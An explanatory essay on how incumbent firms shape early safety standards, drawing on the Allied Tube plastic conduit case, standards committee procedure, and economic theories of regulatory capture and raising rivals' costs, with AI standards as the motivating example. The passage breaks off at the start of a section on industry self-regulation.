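# How established firms shape the early safety standards of a technology they once resisted

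## What "stricter" and "looser" mean for a safety standard

A technical standard is a published document that specifies how to build, test, describe or connect a product. Standards exist for house wiring, toys, medical devices and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Private committees write many standards, and many of their members come from companies, partly because companies employ the engineers who know the product.

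In a number of industries, established firms have resisted a new technology, then sold it, then helped draft its safety standards. Whether their involvement makes the standards stricter or looser, and for whom, matters for AI, where large software companies hold seats on the committees drafting the first formal standards. The answer depends a good deal on what "stricter" means, since a single revision can tighten a standard in one respect and loosen it in another.

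Electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building, is a small, well-documented example. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the US rules for it in the National Electrical Code. In 1980 the Code allowed steel conduit, and Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed adding plastic. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) describes what followed. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the NFPA's annual meeting. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote no. According to counsel in the Supreme Court's transcript of the case, Allied's own contingent was 155 people, including sales agents and a sales director's wife.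 The proposal failed. Indian Head sued under antitrust law and won $3.8 million before trebling, according to Lumbard, the appeals judge who wrote the opinion in its favor.

Allied Tube now belongs to Atkore, an electrical products group that sells more plastic conduit than metal. Atkore's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), gives fiscal 2025 sales of $673.6 million for plastic conduit and fittings and $455.7 million for metal. Two years earlier, plastic had brought in $1.25 billion, more than twice the figure for metal. NYC Department of Buildings' *2018 Electrical Code Revision* lists Raymond Horner of Atkore on the committee that revised New York City's rules for wiring methods and materials, along with a representative of AFC Cable Systems, another Atkore company. EC&M's *Raymond Horner*, a trade magazine profile, places him on panels 3 and 5 of the national Code. Panel 8 handles conduit,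 so how far Atkore has shaped the national rules on plastic conduit is an open question.

### Established firms and entrants

An incumbent is an established firm with a strong position in the market that a new technology threatens or transforms. An entrant comes into that market with the new technology and has no older business to protect. In 1980, Allied Tube was the incumbent and Indian Head's plastic conduit business was the entrant.

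"Incumbent" and "entrant" describe a company's position in one market at one time. Atkore, which sells several hundred million dollars of plastic conduit a year, would be the incumbent if someone introduced a third material. Likewise, a company that trains large AI models may be an entrant in legal research or customer service and an incumbent to a start-up that begins training its own models two years later. A claim that "incumbents" favor some rule therefore needs a market and a date.

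Firms that change sides tend to pass through three stages:

- **Resisting.** The firm tries to keep the new technology out of the market or confine it to a corner, through lawsuits, lobbying, publicity or the standards body itself.
- **Entering.** The firm starts to sell the technology, by developing it or by buying a company that has.
- **Leading.** The firm sends people to the committees, supplies draft text and presses governments to adopt the result.

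The stages can overlap. Allied Tube was active in standard-setting while it was still resisting plastic, and a firm can sell a product for one use while opposing it for another. But the stages do capture a change in interest. A steel producer gains when plastic is hard to approve. Once the same group sells both steel and plastic, it may want easy approval for plastic in general and a demanding test that its own factories already pass. Economists' models of firms' incentives cover this possibility in more detail.

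### How a committee makes a standard

Most standards bodies follow roughly the same steps. Someone proposes a new standard or a change, a committee prepares a draft, outsiders comment, the committee revises, and the members vote. The goal is consensus, which means broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity.

The National Electrical Code has 18 code-making panels. *Code Making Process*, from the trade association Independent Electrical Contractors (IEC), lists manufacturers, inspectors, users, installers, labor, consumers, testing laboratories and special experts among the interests represented on them, and describes a four-step procedure that begins with a public call for proposals. A roster for panel 4 that NFPA (2024) circulated includes an electricians' union, a contractor, the testing laboratory UL, the manufacturers' association and two solar and clean-energy trade groups.

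The voting rule lets a minority block changes, which favors whoever prefers the existing text. To pass, a revision needs votes from a simple majority of eligible members and two thirds of the ballots returned (Caldwell, 2025, *NEC CMP-12 Second Draft FINAL Ballot Results (A2025)*). Panel 12 had 21 eligible members, and 19 returned ballots. A revision therefore needed 13 votes, and seven members voting no could have stopped it, although none was stopped in that round.

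Influence on a standard begins well before the vote. In *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge (2026) write that committee members negotiate "all aspects of the standard, including its scope, key definitions and content". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting for a long time, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory for its report *Bias baked in* that work often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions, and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame". If a company submits its internal policy and the committee adopts something close to it, the company has little to change when the standard takes effect.

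Companies also have more ordinary reasons to take part. *Why We Choose to Get Involved in the Creation of Cable Standards*, by an employee of the cable maker Belden who has served on panel 16 since 1995, mentions professional contacts, early knowledge of proposed changes, the chance to object, and time to prepare for new requirements. Early knowledge is useful even to a member who never changes the text, so a seat on a committee is weak evidence that a firm swayed the outcome.

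A firm's compliance with procedure also does not settle much. Allied Tube had complied with the letter of the NFPA's rules, but the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that this was no defense. Companies that lobby a government are immune from antitrust suits over the laws they obtain. The Court refused to extend that immunity to an economically interested firm that helps decide a private association's standard, where the harm comes from the standard's own effect in the market. The majority reasoned that the benefits of a private standard depend on safeguards that stop interested members from biasing the process.

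### How a voluntary document gains legal force

A safety standard becomes binding most directly when a law cites it. The Electrical Code is not a federal law, but state and local governments can write it into their own, as EC&M's *November 2025* (2025) issue explains. Gallo's *National Electrical Code (NEC)* (2024) reports that the code has been adopted in all 50 states and that building inspectors, fire marshals and electrical inspectors enforce it. The law usually lags behind the committee because each government adopts a particular edition, and different states have different editions in force. A US Department of Energy worker-safety rule specifically requires the 2017 edition, and the department's contractors have since had to assess newer editions separately, as in EFCOG's *Technical Evaluation of the Changes in NFPA 70 between 2020 and 2023*. A committee can therefore tighten or loosen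 its text years before legal requirements change.

If a city or a hospital chain contracts to buy only equipment that meets a standard, suppliers who want the business must comply, even if no law requires it. Insurers and distributors can have a similar effect. In the conduit case, private certification laboratories, insurance underwriters, contractors and distributors all treated the Code as the measure of an acceptable product, so exclusion from it hurt plastic conduit even apart from the Code's legal force.

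In liability cases, lawyers for an injured person may cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done, while the maker may cite its compliance with the standard as evidence of reasonable care. Courts need not accept either argument as conclusive, but a company that ignores a well-known standard takes a risk.

A presumption of compliance is stronger. The legislature states a general duty, and a company that follows an approved standard counts as having met that duty unless somebody shows otherwise. The European Union uses its "harmonised" standards this way. Companies can still prove compliance in another way, but few have reason to when following the standard is easier.

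According to Hennessy and Mügge, legislators leave the details to standards bodies partly because they lack the technical expertise and partly because a standard is easier to update than a statute. Hennessy and Mügge also mention that standards bodies can settle sensitive matters away from public questioning, which gives legislators another reason to delegate.

### Four questions in place of one

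Whether keeping plastic conduit out of the Electrical Code made the code stricter depends partly on whether plastic was more dangerous than steel. If it was, the exclusion protected the public, but if plastic was as safe, the exclusion protected steel producers and made wiring no safer. The Supreme Court ruled on antitrust immunity and did not decide whether plastic was as safe as steel. Even if that question were settled, "stricter" would still combine four separate matters.

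Stringency is how hard a standard's requirements are to meet for the products it covers, such as how high a temperature a part must survive or how low an error rate a system must have. Some standards have no stringency. A taxonomy, for example, sorts products into named classes without setting any safety requirement, though the sorting can matter a great deal if a law attaches duties to one of the classes.

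A standard's scope is the set of products and firms it covers. Conduit makers fought over scope long after 1980. EC&M's *NFPA Board Hears Appeals* describes an exception in the Code that allowed plastic conduit and tubing in some places of assembly, such as restaurants, hotel meeting rooms and church chapels, provided it ran inside walls or above ceilings with a 15-minute fire rating or similar. Allied Tube appealed to have the exception deleted. A successful appeal would have changed only the list of buildings where contractors could use plastic, not the 15-minute figure.

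How strict a standard is depends partly on who checks compliance, which may be the maker, a rival, a third party or the state. Atkore's *Product Quality and Safety* describes internal audits for products the company certifies itself and external audits of its products at least once a quarter. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of "high-risk" systems, those used in areas such as education or critical infrastructure, may assess themselves, which Corporate Europe Observatory counts as a victory for industry lobbying. A strict requirement that is checked leniently can be weaker in practice than a modest one that is checked closely. The argument for self-assessment is that outside checks take time and money, and the maker often knows the product best.

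Some costs of a safety rule rise with sales, such as a thicker steel casing on each unit. Others are fixed, so they are the same for large and small firms. A $300,000 laboratory test adds $10 to each unit for a company that sells 30,000 units and $300 for one that sells 1,000. A large firm may therefore back a rule because it burdens competitors more, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Taking part in the drafting also takes fees and staff time, and small firms can seldom send several people as multinationals do. A loose standard can harm the people in a building if its wiring catches fire.

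An invented case shows how far stringency and scope can pull apart. Suppose a standard for home battery packs requires every pack to survive 30 minutes at 130 °C. A new edition raises this to an hour at 150 °C but covers only packs above 5 kilowatt-hours. Suppose also that, in a year, one in 10,000 packs that pass the old test catches fire, one in 20,000 that pass the new test, and three in 10,000 that face no test. With 100,000 packs in use, of which 60,000 are small, the expected number of fires is:

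| Pack size | Packs in use | Fires a year, old edition | Fires a year, new edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 kWh | 40,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 kWh or less | 60,000 | 6 | 18 |
| All | 100,000 | 10 | 20 |

The new edition's test is harder and packs that pass it are twice as safe, but the number of fires doubles. If small packs made up a fifth of the total, there would be ten fires under either edition. If they made up less than a fifth, the new edition would be safer. The test temperature alone is therefore not enough to tell which edition is safer.

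The same edition also affects firms differently depending on the size of the packs they make. If the established firms make mostly small packs and entrants make large ones, the entrants bear the cost of the harder test, while the standard no longer covers most of what the established firms make. If the product lines were reversed, the burden would be too, with no change to the text. In either case, a company could honestly announce that it had supported the toughest heat test in the industry.

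### The problem of inference

The Electrical Code has a new edition every three years, whether or not an established firm has entered the market. Gallo gives emerging technologies, safety concerns and industry advances as the reasons for revision. Whenever a firm enters, the Code will therefore change within about three years, so the change alone doesn't show that the firm caused it.

Several other causes could produce the same sequence. An accident may have forced the committee to act, or a regulator may have threatened to write its own rule if the committee did nothing. The technology may also have matured. Engineers learn which failures matter, tests improve, and later products can routinely meet requirements that early ones could not. A standard can also loosen as a technology matures, when experience shows that an early precaution was unnecessary.

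The prospect of a clear standard can also lead a firm to enter the field, since large companies often wait until a technology looks safe enough, and its rules settled enough, to justify the investment. In that case, the firm's arrival explains little about the standard.

The order of events can rule out some explanations. The Code already allowed plastic conduit in restaurants and chapels when Allied Tube, still an opponent of plastic, appealed against it, so the company's later interest in selling plastic cannot explain why the panel allowed it there. Drafts and ballots help more, because they can link a particular sentence to the person who proposed it. The NFPA circulates vote counts with members' explanations for each revision. The European committee on AI publishes no list of participants, so outsiders have far less evidence.

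Comparing places and product lines can also help show whether established firms caused a standard to tighten. If it tightened equally where they had not entered, their entry is a poor explanation. If it tightened only where they had entered, and only in requirements their own products already met, the case against them is much stronger. Even then, some doubt remains, because large firms may choose to enter the product lines that regulators were already watching most closely.

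## What economic theory predicts

An established firm can gain or lose from a strict safety standard, and economists have studied both possibilities for more than fifty years. Most of their models concern laws and government regulators, but firms on a private standards committee face much the same incentives if a law, an insurer or a large customer will later require its standard.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

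For most of the twentieth century, economists tended to see regulation as a benevolent government's response to market failures such as pollution and monopoly. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can ask the state for cash, control over who may enter its market, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer entry barriers over cash, because a subsidy would soon attract newcomers who would claim a share of it.

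Industries often get the rules they ask for because a rule that costs each consumer a few dollars may be worth millions to each producer. Few consumers bother to learn about it, and a small group of producers can organize more easily than a large public.

Stigler mainly tested his theory on trucks, then a new technology. In the 1920s, trucks began to take short-distance freight from the railroads, and by the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a 14,000-pound payload if they served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found tighter limits where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railroads most, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks.

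This evidence also fits a more innocent explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that thinly populated states may have both longer railroad hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. A legislature concerned only with safety might have chosen similar limits. They also object that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without showing that one existed.

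Industries often oppose new regulation, which is a further difficulty for Stigler's theory. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, discusses this in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Industries resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labor laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s, but they usually had a prominent part in running those laws once they existed. Peltzman argues that firms prefer the status quo because they have spent years learning to work with existing institutions, and a new regime makes that knowledge obsolete. On this account, regulatory capture, the steering of rules away from the public interest and towards the interest of those regulated, explains what happens after a rule is adopted better than it explains why the rule is adopted.

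### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can help some firms in an industry and hurt others, though capture theory treats the industry as a bloc. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when a dominant firm profits from making its competitors' production more expensive. This can be profitable immediately, even if the competitors survive, because firms with higher costs produce less. Selling below cost until a competitor fails, the better-known tactic, means losing money now in the hope of recovering it later. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a way to exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

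A standard that costs every firm the same amount can raise a large firm's profit by driving out small rivals. Suppose a large firm has sales of 800, ten small rivals have sales of 20 each, and every firm earns a profit of 10% on its sales. The large firm makes 80 a year and each rival makes 2. A new standard then requires a test program that costs every firm 3 a year. Each rival would now lose 1 a year, so all ten leave. The large firm also pays 3, but if it picks up 60% of the rivals' sales, it earns another 12 and its profit rises to 89.

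| Rule | Rivals that stay | Large firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No standard | 10 | 80 |
| Fixed cost of 1.9 | 10 | 78.1 |
| Fixed cost of 2.1 | 0 | 89.9 |
| Fixed cost of 3 | 0 | 89 |
| Cost of 1% of sales | 10 | 72 |

A cost of 1% of sales leaves each rival with a profit of 1.8, so none leaves the market and the large firm loses 8. The large firm recovers the fixed cost of 3 if it picks up just 15% of the rivals' sales. It does best with a fixed cost just above 2, because a stricter standard would raise its own costs without removing any more rivals. A firm with this motive therefore wants a standard just strict enough to drive out its rivals.

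The strategy fails against a single rival of similar profitability. If one firm makes the other 200 in sales, it earns 20 and easily survives a cost of 3. Only a cost above 20 would drive it out, and the large firm would have to pay that too. The large firm's profit would then be about 72 if it won 60% of the rival's customers, and would only get back to 80 if it won all of them. At 60%, it would need to raise its prices by about 0.9%, without losing customers, to break even. More generally, if *n* rivals each earn *p*, and the large firm picks up a share *s* of their sales, a fixed cost just high enough to remove them changes its profit by *p*(*ns* − 1). With a 60% share, that is a gain of 10 against ten rivals and a loss of 8 against one.

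Salop and Scheffman's own condition covers rivals that stay in the market while prices move. The strategy pays if the price the dominant firm can charge for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise equals the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) multiplied by

1 / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *f*))

where *m* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* is how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise, and *f* is how strongly rivals expand when prices rise. Suppose *m* is 0.8, *e* is 0.5 and *f* is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $4. If buyers readily do without the product, the price hardly moves and the dominant firm has little to gain.

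Early work on how firms raise their rivals' costs dealt mostly with variable costs (Hviid and Olczak, *Raising rivals fixed costs*). More recent models include many firms of different sizes and give fixed costs a larger role. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) predicts that large firms lobby for rules that raise fixed costs and that no firm lobbies for a rule that raises only the cost per unit, and it tests both predictions on US lobbying reports. *The Distributional Effects of Lobbying* (Valdez, 2022) finds that firms above a certain size gain from higher fixed operating costs and smaller firms lose. Higher costs of entering the market, by contrast, protect the firms already there, including the weakest.

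In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021) model a self-interested policymaker who sets a minimum technology standard that only the leading firm can meet and takes a share of the extra profit. A leader far ahead of its competitor needs the standard less and will pay less for it, so the policymaker withdraws protection to let the competitor catch up. The leader foresees this and stops investing just before it gets that far ahead. The standard then keeps out the competitor while the technology stagnates.

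### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that would profit from a regulation has a better chance of getting it with allies who have no commercial stake. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named this alliance after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition.

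Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome attempts to remove expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that firms often want protection from competition and technological change, and that a rule can provide it while the public sees only the rule's stated purpose. Regulators also have reasons to support such rules, since a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce.

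Yandle's account implies that motives are poor evidence of whether a rule is good. In the conduit dispute, a firefighter worried about smoke from burning plastic and a steel producer worried about sales could have cast the same vote. They might disagree over details such as exemptions and testing fees, which matter a great deal to the producer but may hardly interest the firefighter. The theory does not predict how strict the resulting rule will be, and Yandle later called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

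His essay also explains why a firm might turn against a rule that once protected it. Regulation gave AT&T a telephone monopoly but barred it from newer fields that its own inventions had helped create. When microwave, computer and satellite technology made those fields more promising than the old business, the protection lost much of its value.

### Reasons to want a looser rule

A firm that has built factories around one design may have to write them off if a standard requires another, while a new entrant can design for the standard from the start. Macedoni and Weinberger add such adjustment costs to their model and find that these costs can lead a firm to oppose stricter rules. A common solution is a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms or products from a new requirement. Carrigan and Coglianese note that any such clause raises the relative costs of new entrants. The standard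 becomes stricter, but the equipment already in use, which may be more dangerous, stays unchanged.

Liability also gives established firms a reason to oppose stricter standards. If a new edition of a standard requires a part to survive 150 °C, an injured customer's lawyer can ask why the firm sold a million parts that met only the old limit of 130 °C. The new edition doesn't prove that the older parts were defective, but the risk is greater for an established firm, which has far more of them in use than an entrant does and more assets to pay damages. However, liability can also make a firm welcome a standard that its products already meet.

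Firms may also fear a ratchet effect, in which showing that a safer product is possible could force them to make every product that safe. Analysts have accused US carmakers of deliberately slowing emissions research in the 1970s for this reason. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) combines this fear with the gain from burdening rivals in one model of environmental regulation.

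In Puller's model, a regulator first announces what fraction of the harm from each unit all firms must remove. Each firm then chooses how much research to do to make compliance cheaper. The regulator looks at the results and may change the standard, after which the firms compete for customers. More research generally leads to a tougher standard, which raises the innovator's own costs but also its rivals' costs. Puller compared this regulator with one that must keep to its first announcement:

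| Market | Can the regulator revise the standard? | Harm removed per unit | Research (model units) | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | No | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | Yes | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | No | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | Yes | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

If the regulator is free to tighten the rule, a monopolist does no research, because it has no rival to burden. With two firms, each firm that cuts back on research risks letting the other innovate and benefit from the tougher standard. Copying weakens this pressure. If 40% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, research falls by half, and at 80% it stops.

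The effect of a cost advantage is less regular. If one firm can comply slightly more cheaply than the other, it gains almost nothing by innovating, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep both in business. If its advantage is large, it innovates heavily and the regulator sets a standard that drives the other firm out. If the advantage is larger still, the regulator abandons regulation. Puller warns that these results depend on the equations and values chosen, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

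Puller cites refrigerators as a case where the gain from burdening rivals seems to have been the stronger incentive. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient models and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules, and a vice president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool was using regulation to gain an advantage. The model suggests the opposite may happen if all the established firms in an industry do their research together, because no one firm can then get ahead of the others, and the group may behave more like the monopolist.

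### When the regulator must ask the firms

In Puller's model, the regulator can see what the firms have achieved. But the people who understand a very new technology best often work for firms that stand to gain or lose from the regulator's decision. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator in this position, who must either prohibit an innovation or approve it in one of several forms.

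In one model, an established firm holds the current market, and several entrants want to replace it. Each has its own version of the innovation, and the best version takes the whole market. The firms know how good each version is, but the regulator does not and can only listen to their recommendations.

An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even with a harmful product. The regulator therefore learns nothing about safety from its advice. The established firm already earns a profit, and it recommends approval only if it would win the market with a better product than its current one. A cautious regulator can trust that recommendation. But the firm also does not recommend safe, useful innovations that would let a competitor win.

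The harm from this silence grows with the number of competitors. Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of being better than the present product. With no entrants, the established firm recommends approval half the time, exactly when it should. With four entrants, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five versions is an improvement, but the established firm recommends approval only 19% of the time. A regulator who prohibits by default and listens only to that firm will miss most of the good innovations. She looks captured, although in the model nobody has bribed or misled her and she makes the best use of what she hears.

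If the established firm buys the best entrant, it owns the winning version and switches to recommending approval. The regulator agrees, although the product's safety has not changed. If the regulator can choose among several forms of approval, such as different limits on use, the firm recommends whichever earns it the most among the forms that let it win the market. A different form might have led to a better product from another firm.

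Callander and Li see a similar pattern in the history of FM radio. RCA, which dominated AM broadcasting in the 1930s, told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with AM and with early television. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade, and RCA profited from FM when it finally arrived.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that a product more profitable than the present one is always better for society too, which is doubtful for many safety questions. When the victims of an accident are not the customers, a firm could win the market with a dangerous product and recommend it sincerely, and its advice would be much less useful. Callander and Li also limit the model to innovations that are hard to reverse and for which firms cannot offer hard evidence. A regulator who can run a small trial has less need to rely on anyone's word.

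### The public-interest case for established firms

An established firm may also improve a standard, because it may have years of accident reports, customer complaints and failed prototypes that no regulator has seen. An electrical company that has watched connectors overheat for decades knows something about connectors in solar panels, even if it came late to solar. Callander and Li's model supports part of this argument, since the established firm's recommendation to approve is the only one from which the regulator learns something about quality.

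An established firm also has a reputation to protect, and it risks losing customers in all its markets if its new product injures someone. A start-up with one product and little money has less to lose and may go bankrupt before it pays its victims. This gives the established firm a reason to want careful rules for the whole market, since one competitor's accident can frighten buyers away from everyone's products. The argument is weaker for harms that appear slowly or that nobody can trace to a particular maker.

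The third advantage is money for testing. In the example above, the test program costs the large firm less than 0.4% of its sales and each small rival 15%. This difference is also what made the program useful for driving rivals out. A test that finds nothing would have the same effect on the market as one that finds dangerous products, so the cost figures don't show whether the test improves safety. It helps to know whether the test catches failures that a cheaper one would miss, and whether the firm would support shared laboratories or lower fees for small companies, which it should oppose if it wants fewer competitors but not if it wants safer products.

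The two motives can also work together to improve safety. Macedoni and Weinberger point out that pressure from large firms can lead a government to reduce harm further than it would if it cared only about consumers. Buyers may face higher prices and fewer suppliers as a result.

### What should change when a firm changes sides

These theories imply that a firm's position on a standard should change in several respects when it starts to sell the technology it opposed.

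| Part of the standard | What the firm should favor while resisting | What it should favor after entering |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A ban, or a short list of permitted uses | Approval for the uses its own products serve, and exemptions for its older equipment |
| Stringency | Requirements the new technology cannot yet meet | Requirements its own version already meets |
| Verification | Outside approval before any sale | Outside testing if its rivals are small, self-certification if they are as large as it is |
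| Compliance cost | Any cost that falls on the new technology | Fixed costs in preference to costs per unit |

The standard should therefore become looser on whether anyone may sell the technology, but it may become stricter on the conditions for selling it. A firm that stops demanding a ban and instead demands a costly certificate has softened its position, even if the new standard is longer and more detailed than the old one.

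Theory also predicts that support for expensive tests will be strongest among large firms that face many small competitors, and weak where two or three firms of similar size share the market. A firm whose safety technology is hard to copy would be expected to show it to the committee and ask that it be required. If competitors could copy it within months, the firm has more reason to keep quiet about it.

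The timing of a firm's advice is another test of its motives. On Callander and Li's account, the advice should change when the firm acquires a competitive version of the technology, even if no new safety evidence has appeared. If the firm acts out of concern for the public, its advice should change in response to accidents and test results, and it should ask for the same protection on its older products. The two explanations are hard to separate if a firm enters the market just as the evidence improves.

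*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes how an industry forms around a new technology and grows into an interest group of its own. A firm that entered late and now leads the market should respond to the next new technology much as it responded to the last one.

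## What studies of lobbying and voluntary programmes find

Economic theory predicts that large firms will back rules with high fixed costs and that small firms will oppose them. Researchers can check this in the United States, where the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report their work. Each report gives the amount spent and a short description of the issues, but many descriptions leave out the client's position.

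### Which firms ask for stricter rules

Macedoni and Weinberger inferred the missing positions from the wording of the reports. Searching for "support" and "oppose" gives wrong answers. One company reported supporting a resolution in Congress that rejected an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finding on greenhouse gases, so it was opposing regulation. Other reports contain "opposition" only because the word is in a bill's title. For a 2024 draft, the two economists read about 3,000 reports and sorted them into support for stricter rules, opposition, and unknown. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from sorted examples, to sort the rest.

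The 2026 version covers more than 20,000 reports, and its classifier is 86–87% accurate. According to Macedoni and Weinberger, a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same capital. The pattern also holds when they measure size by employment or market share. It is strongest in concentrated industries, such as beverages and tobacco, and in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys.

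The pattern fits the theory, but a large firm could support a rule for other reasons. Macedoni and Weinberger tested three:

- The firm may support a rule in order to shape its details. They used lobbying expenditure to measure this.
- It may want to advertise the quality of its products, which they measured by spending on research.
- It may be protecting its reputation, which they measured by ratings of its environmental and social conduct.

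Each factor was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but none explained the link with size. The first test matters most for safety standards but is the least conclusive. Two firms can spend the same amount on lobbying even if one only wants the rule passed and the other wants to write its definitions.

Firms with large physical investments, heavy debt and equipment that is hard to repurpose are less likely to support regulation, as the adjustment costs in Macedoni and Weinberger's model would suggest. Firms whose assets are mostly intangible, such as patents, are more likely to support it. Many established firms facing a new technology are both large and heavily invested in old equipment, so the findings on size and on assets point in opposite directions for them.

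The evidence that larger firms are more likely to support stricter rules is stronger than the evidence on how much more likely they are. In the 2024 draft, a firm with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules, but that estimate came from a different set of reports and did not hold capital constant. The draft's classifier also found very little opposition. Among the reports that the economists had sorted by hand and that took a clear side, 79% supported stricter rules, compared with 97% among those the classifier sorted. The hand-sorted reports covered selected topics and used unusually clear language, which may explain some of the gap, but the classifier may also have missed many opponents.

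Most lobbying reports do not show clearly which side the firm took. In the draft, smaller firms were more likely than large ones to reveal their position, and Macedoni and Weinberger argue that this makes their estimate too low, if anything. Another bias is possible, because a company may be more willing to put its support for a safety rule in writing than its opposition. The draft counted ExxonMobil as a supporter of tougher regulation in every report where its position could be determined. The draft also left out any firm that lobbied both for and against regulation on the same topic in the same year, as a firm that sells both an old and a new technology might well do.

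Public statements are probably an even poorer guide than lobbying reports. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) finds that a 10% increase in a firm's lobbying is associated with only a 0.7% increase in the positions it takes publicly, and that the firms taking such positions are often not the ones that lobby. The paper covers societal issues in general, so the link may be stronger for rules on a firm's own products.

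### Burdening a rival, or one's own old product

In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, a rule that raises the cost per unit weighs equally on every firm. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), drops that assumption. In her model of two competing firms, each firm's profit is

(*a* − 2*c* + *d*)² / 9

where *a* is the price at which customers stop buying, *c* is what the rule adds to the firm's own cost per unit and *d* is what it adds to its rival's. If *a* is 100, each firm earns about 1,111 without a rule. A rule that costs one firm 2 and its rival 6 raises the first firm's profit to 1,156. If the rival's cost is only 3, the first firm's profit falls to 1,089. The firm gains only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much, so a slight advantage in complying is not enough to make a firm ask for regulation.

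Kennard tested the argument on a 2009 bill to cap US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The aluminum producer Alcoa supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Smelting uses a lot of electricity, and Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda's only smelter bought power from a Missouri utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

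To see whether this was typical, Kennard estimated firms' compliance costs from where they operated, since the bill would make electricity from coal more expensive. Firms often have little choice over location, so it is less likely than a recent investment to reflect their politics. Firms whose competitors faced high expected costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill. Share prices gave some support to the idea that a few firms would profit. After the House of Representatives passed the bill, manufacturers' shares on average did worse than their usual relation to the Dow Jones index predicted, but in many industries a minority did better.

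The House had modeled the bill on a draft from the US Climate Action Partnership, whose members included Alcoa, BP and Duke Energy. This is unusually direct evidence that companies shaped a bill's text. But the bill stalled in the Senate the following year, so their support never produced a binding rule. Studies of which side firms take don't show what rules result, because a firm can ask for a strict rule and get a weak one or none.

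The same calculation can apply within one company's product range. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide it called too dangerous to the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent and been the only seller. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, attributes such cases to patent expiry. Once a patent lapses, competitors can sell cheap copies, and the inventor earns little from the product. If the regulator bans it, farmers need a replacement, and the inventor may have a newer one still under patent.

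Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) describes how Perlman tracked changes from 1996 to 2015 in the limits on pesticide residue on food in the United States, along with companies' requests to change them. She chose pesticides partly because thousands of limits are in force at any time and the requests are public. After she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes. Companies also asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. Testimony to Congress showed that innovative firms had earlier pressed for a regulatory system that made it easier to remove old products in general, along with the generic competition.

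Perlman's study comes closer than the lobbying studies to showing an effect on actual rules, because it covers the limits themselves as well as the requests. It also makes a firm's motives harder to judge, because a request for strict treatment of its own older products looks public-spirited but can be as self-interested as a demand to restrict a competitor.

The stricter limits may still have been necessary, since evidence of harm can build up over a pesticide's years of use, and a few measured safety characteristics may not capture all of it. The difficulty for regulators is that the company chooses when to supply or withhold the information.

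### Responsible Care and the problem of outside checks

The studies above concern government rules. When an industry writes its own standard, the firms decide both the requirements and who checks compliance. Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, finds that they appear only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

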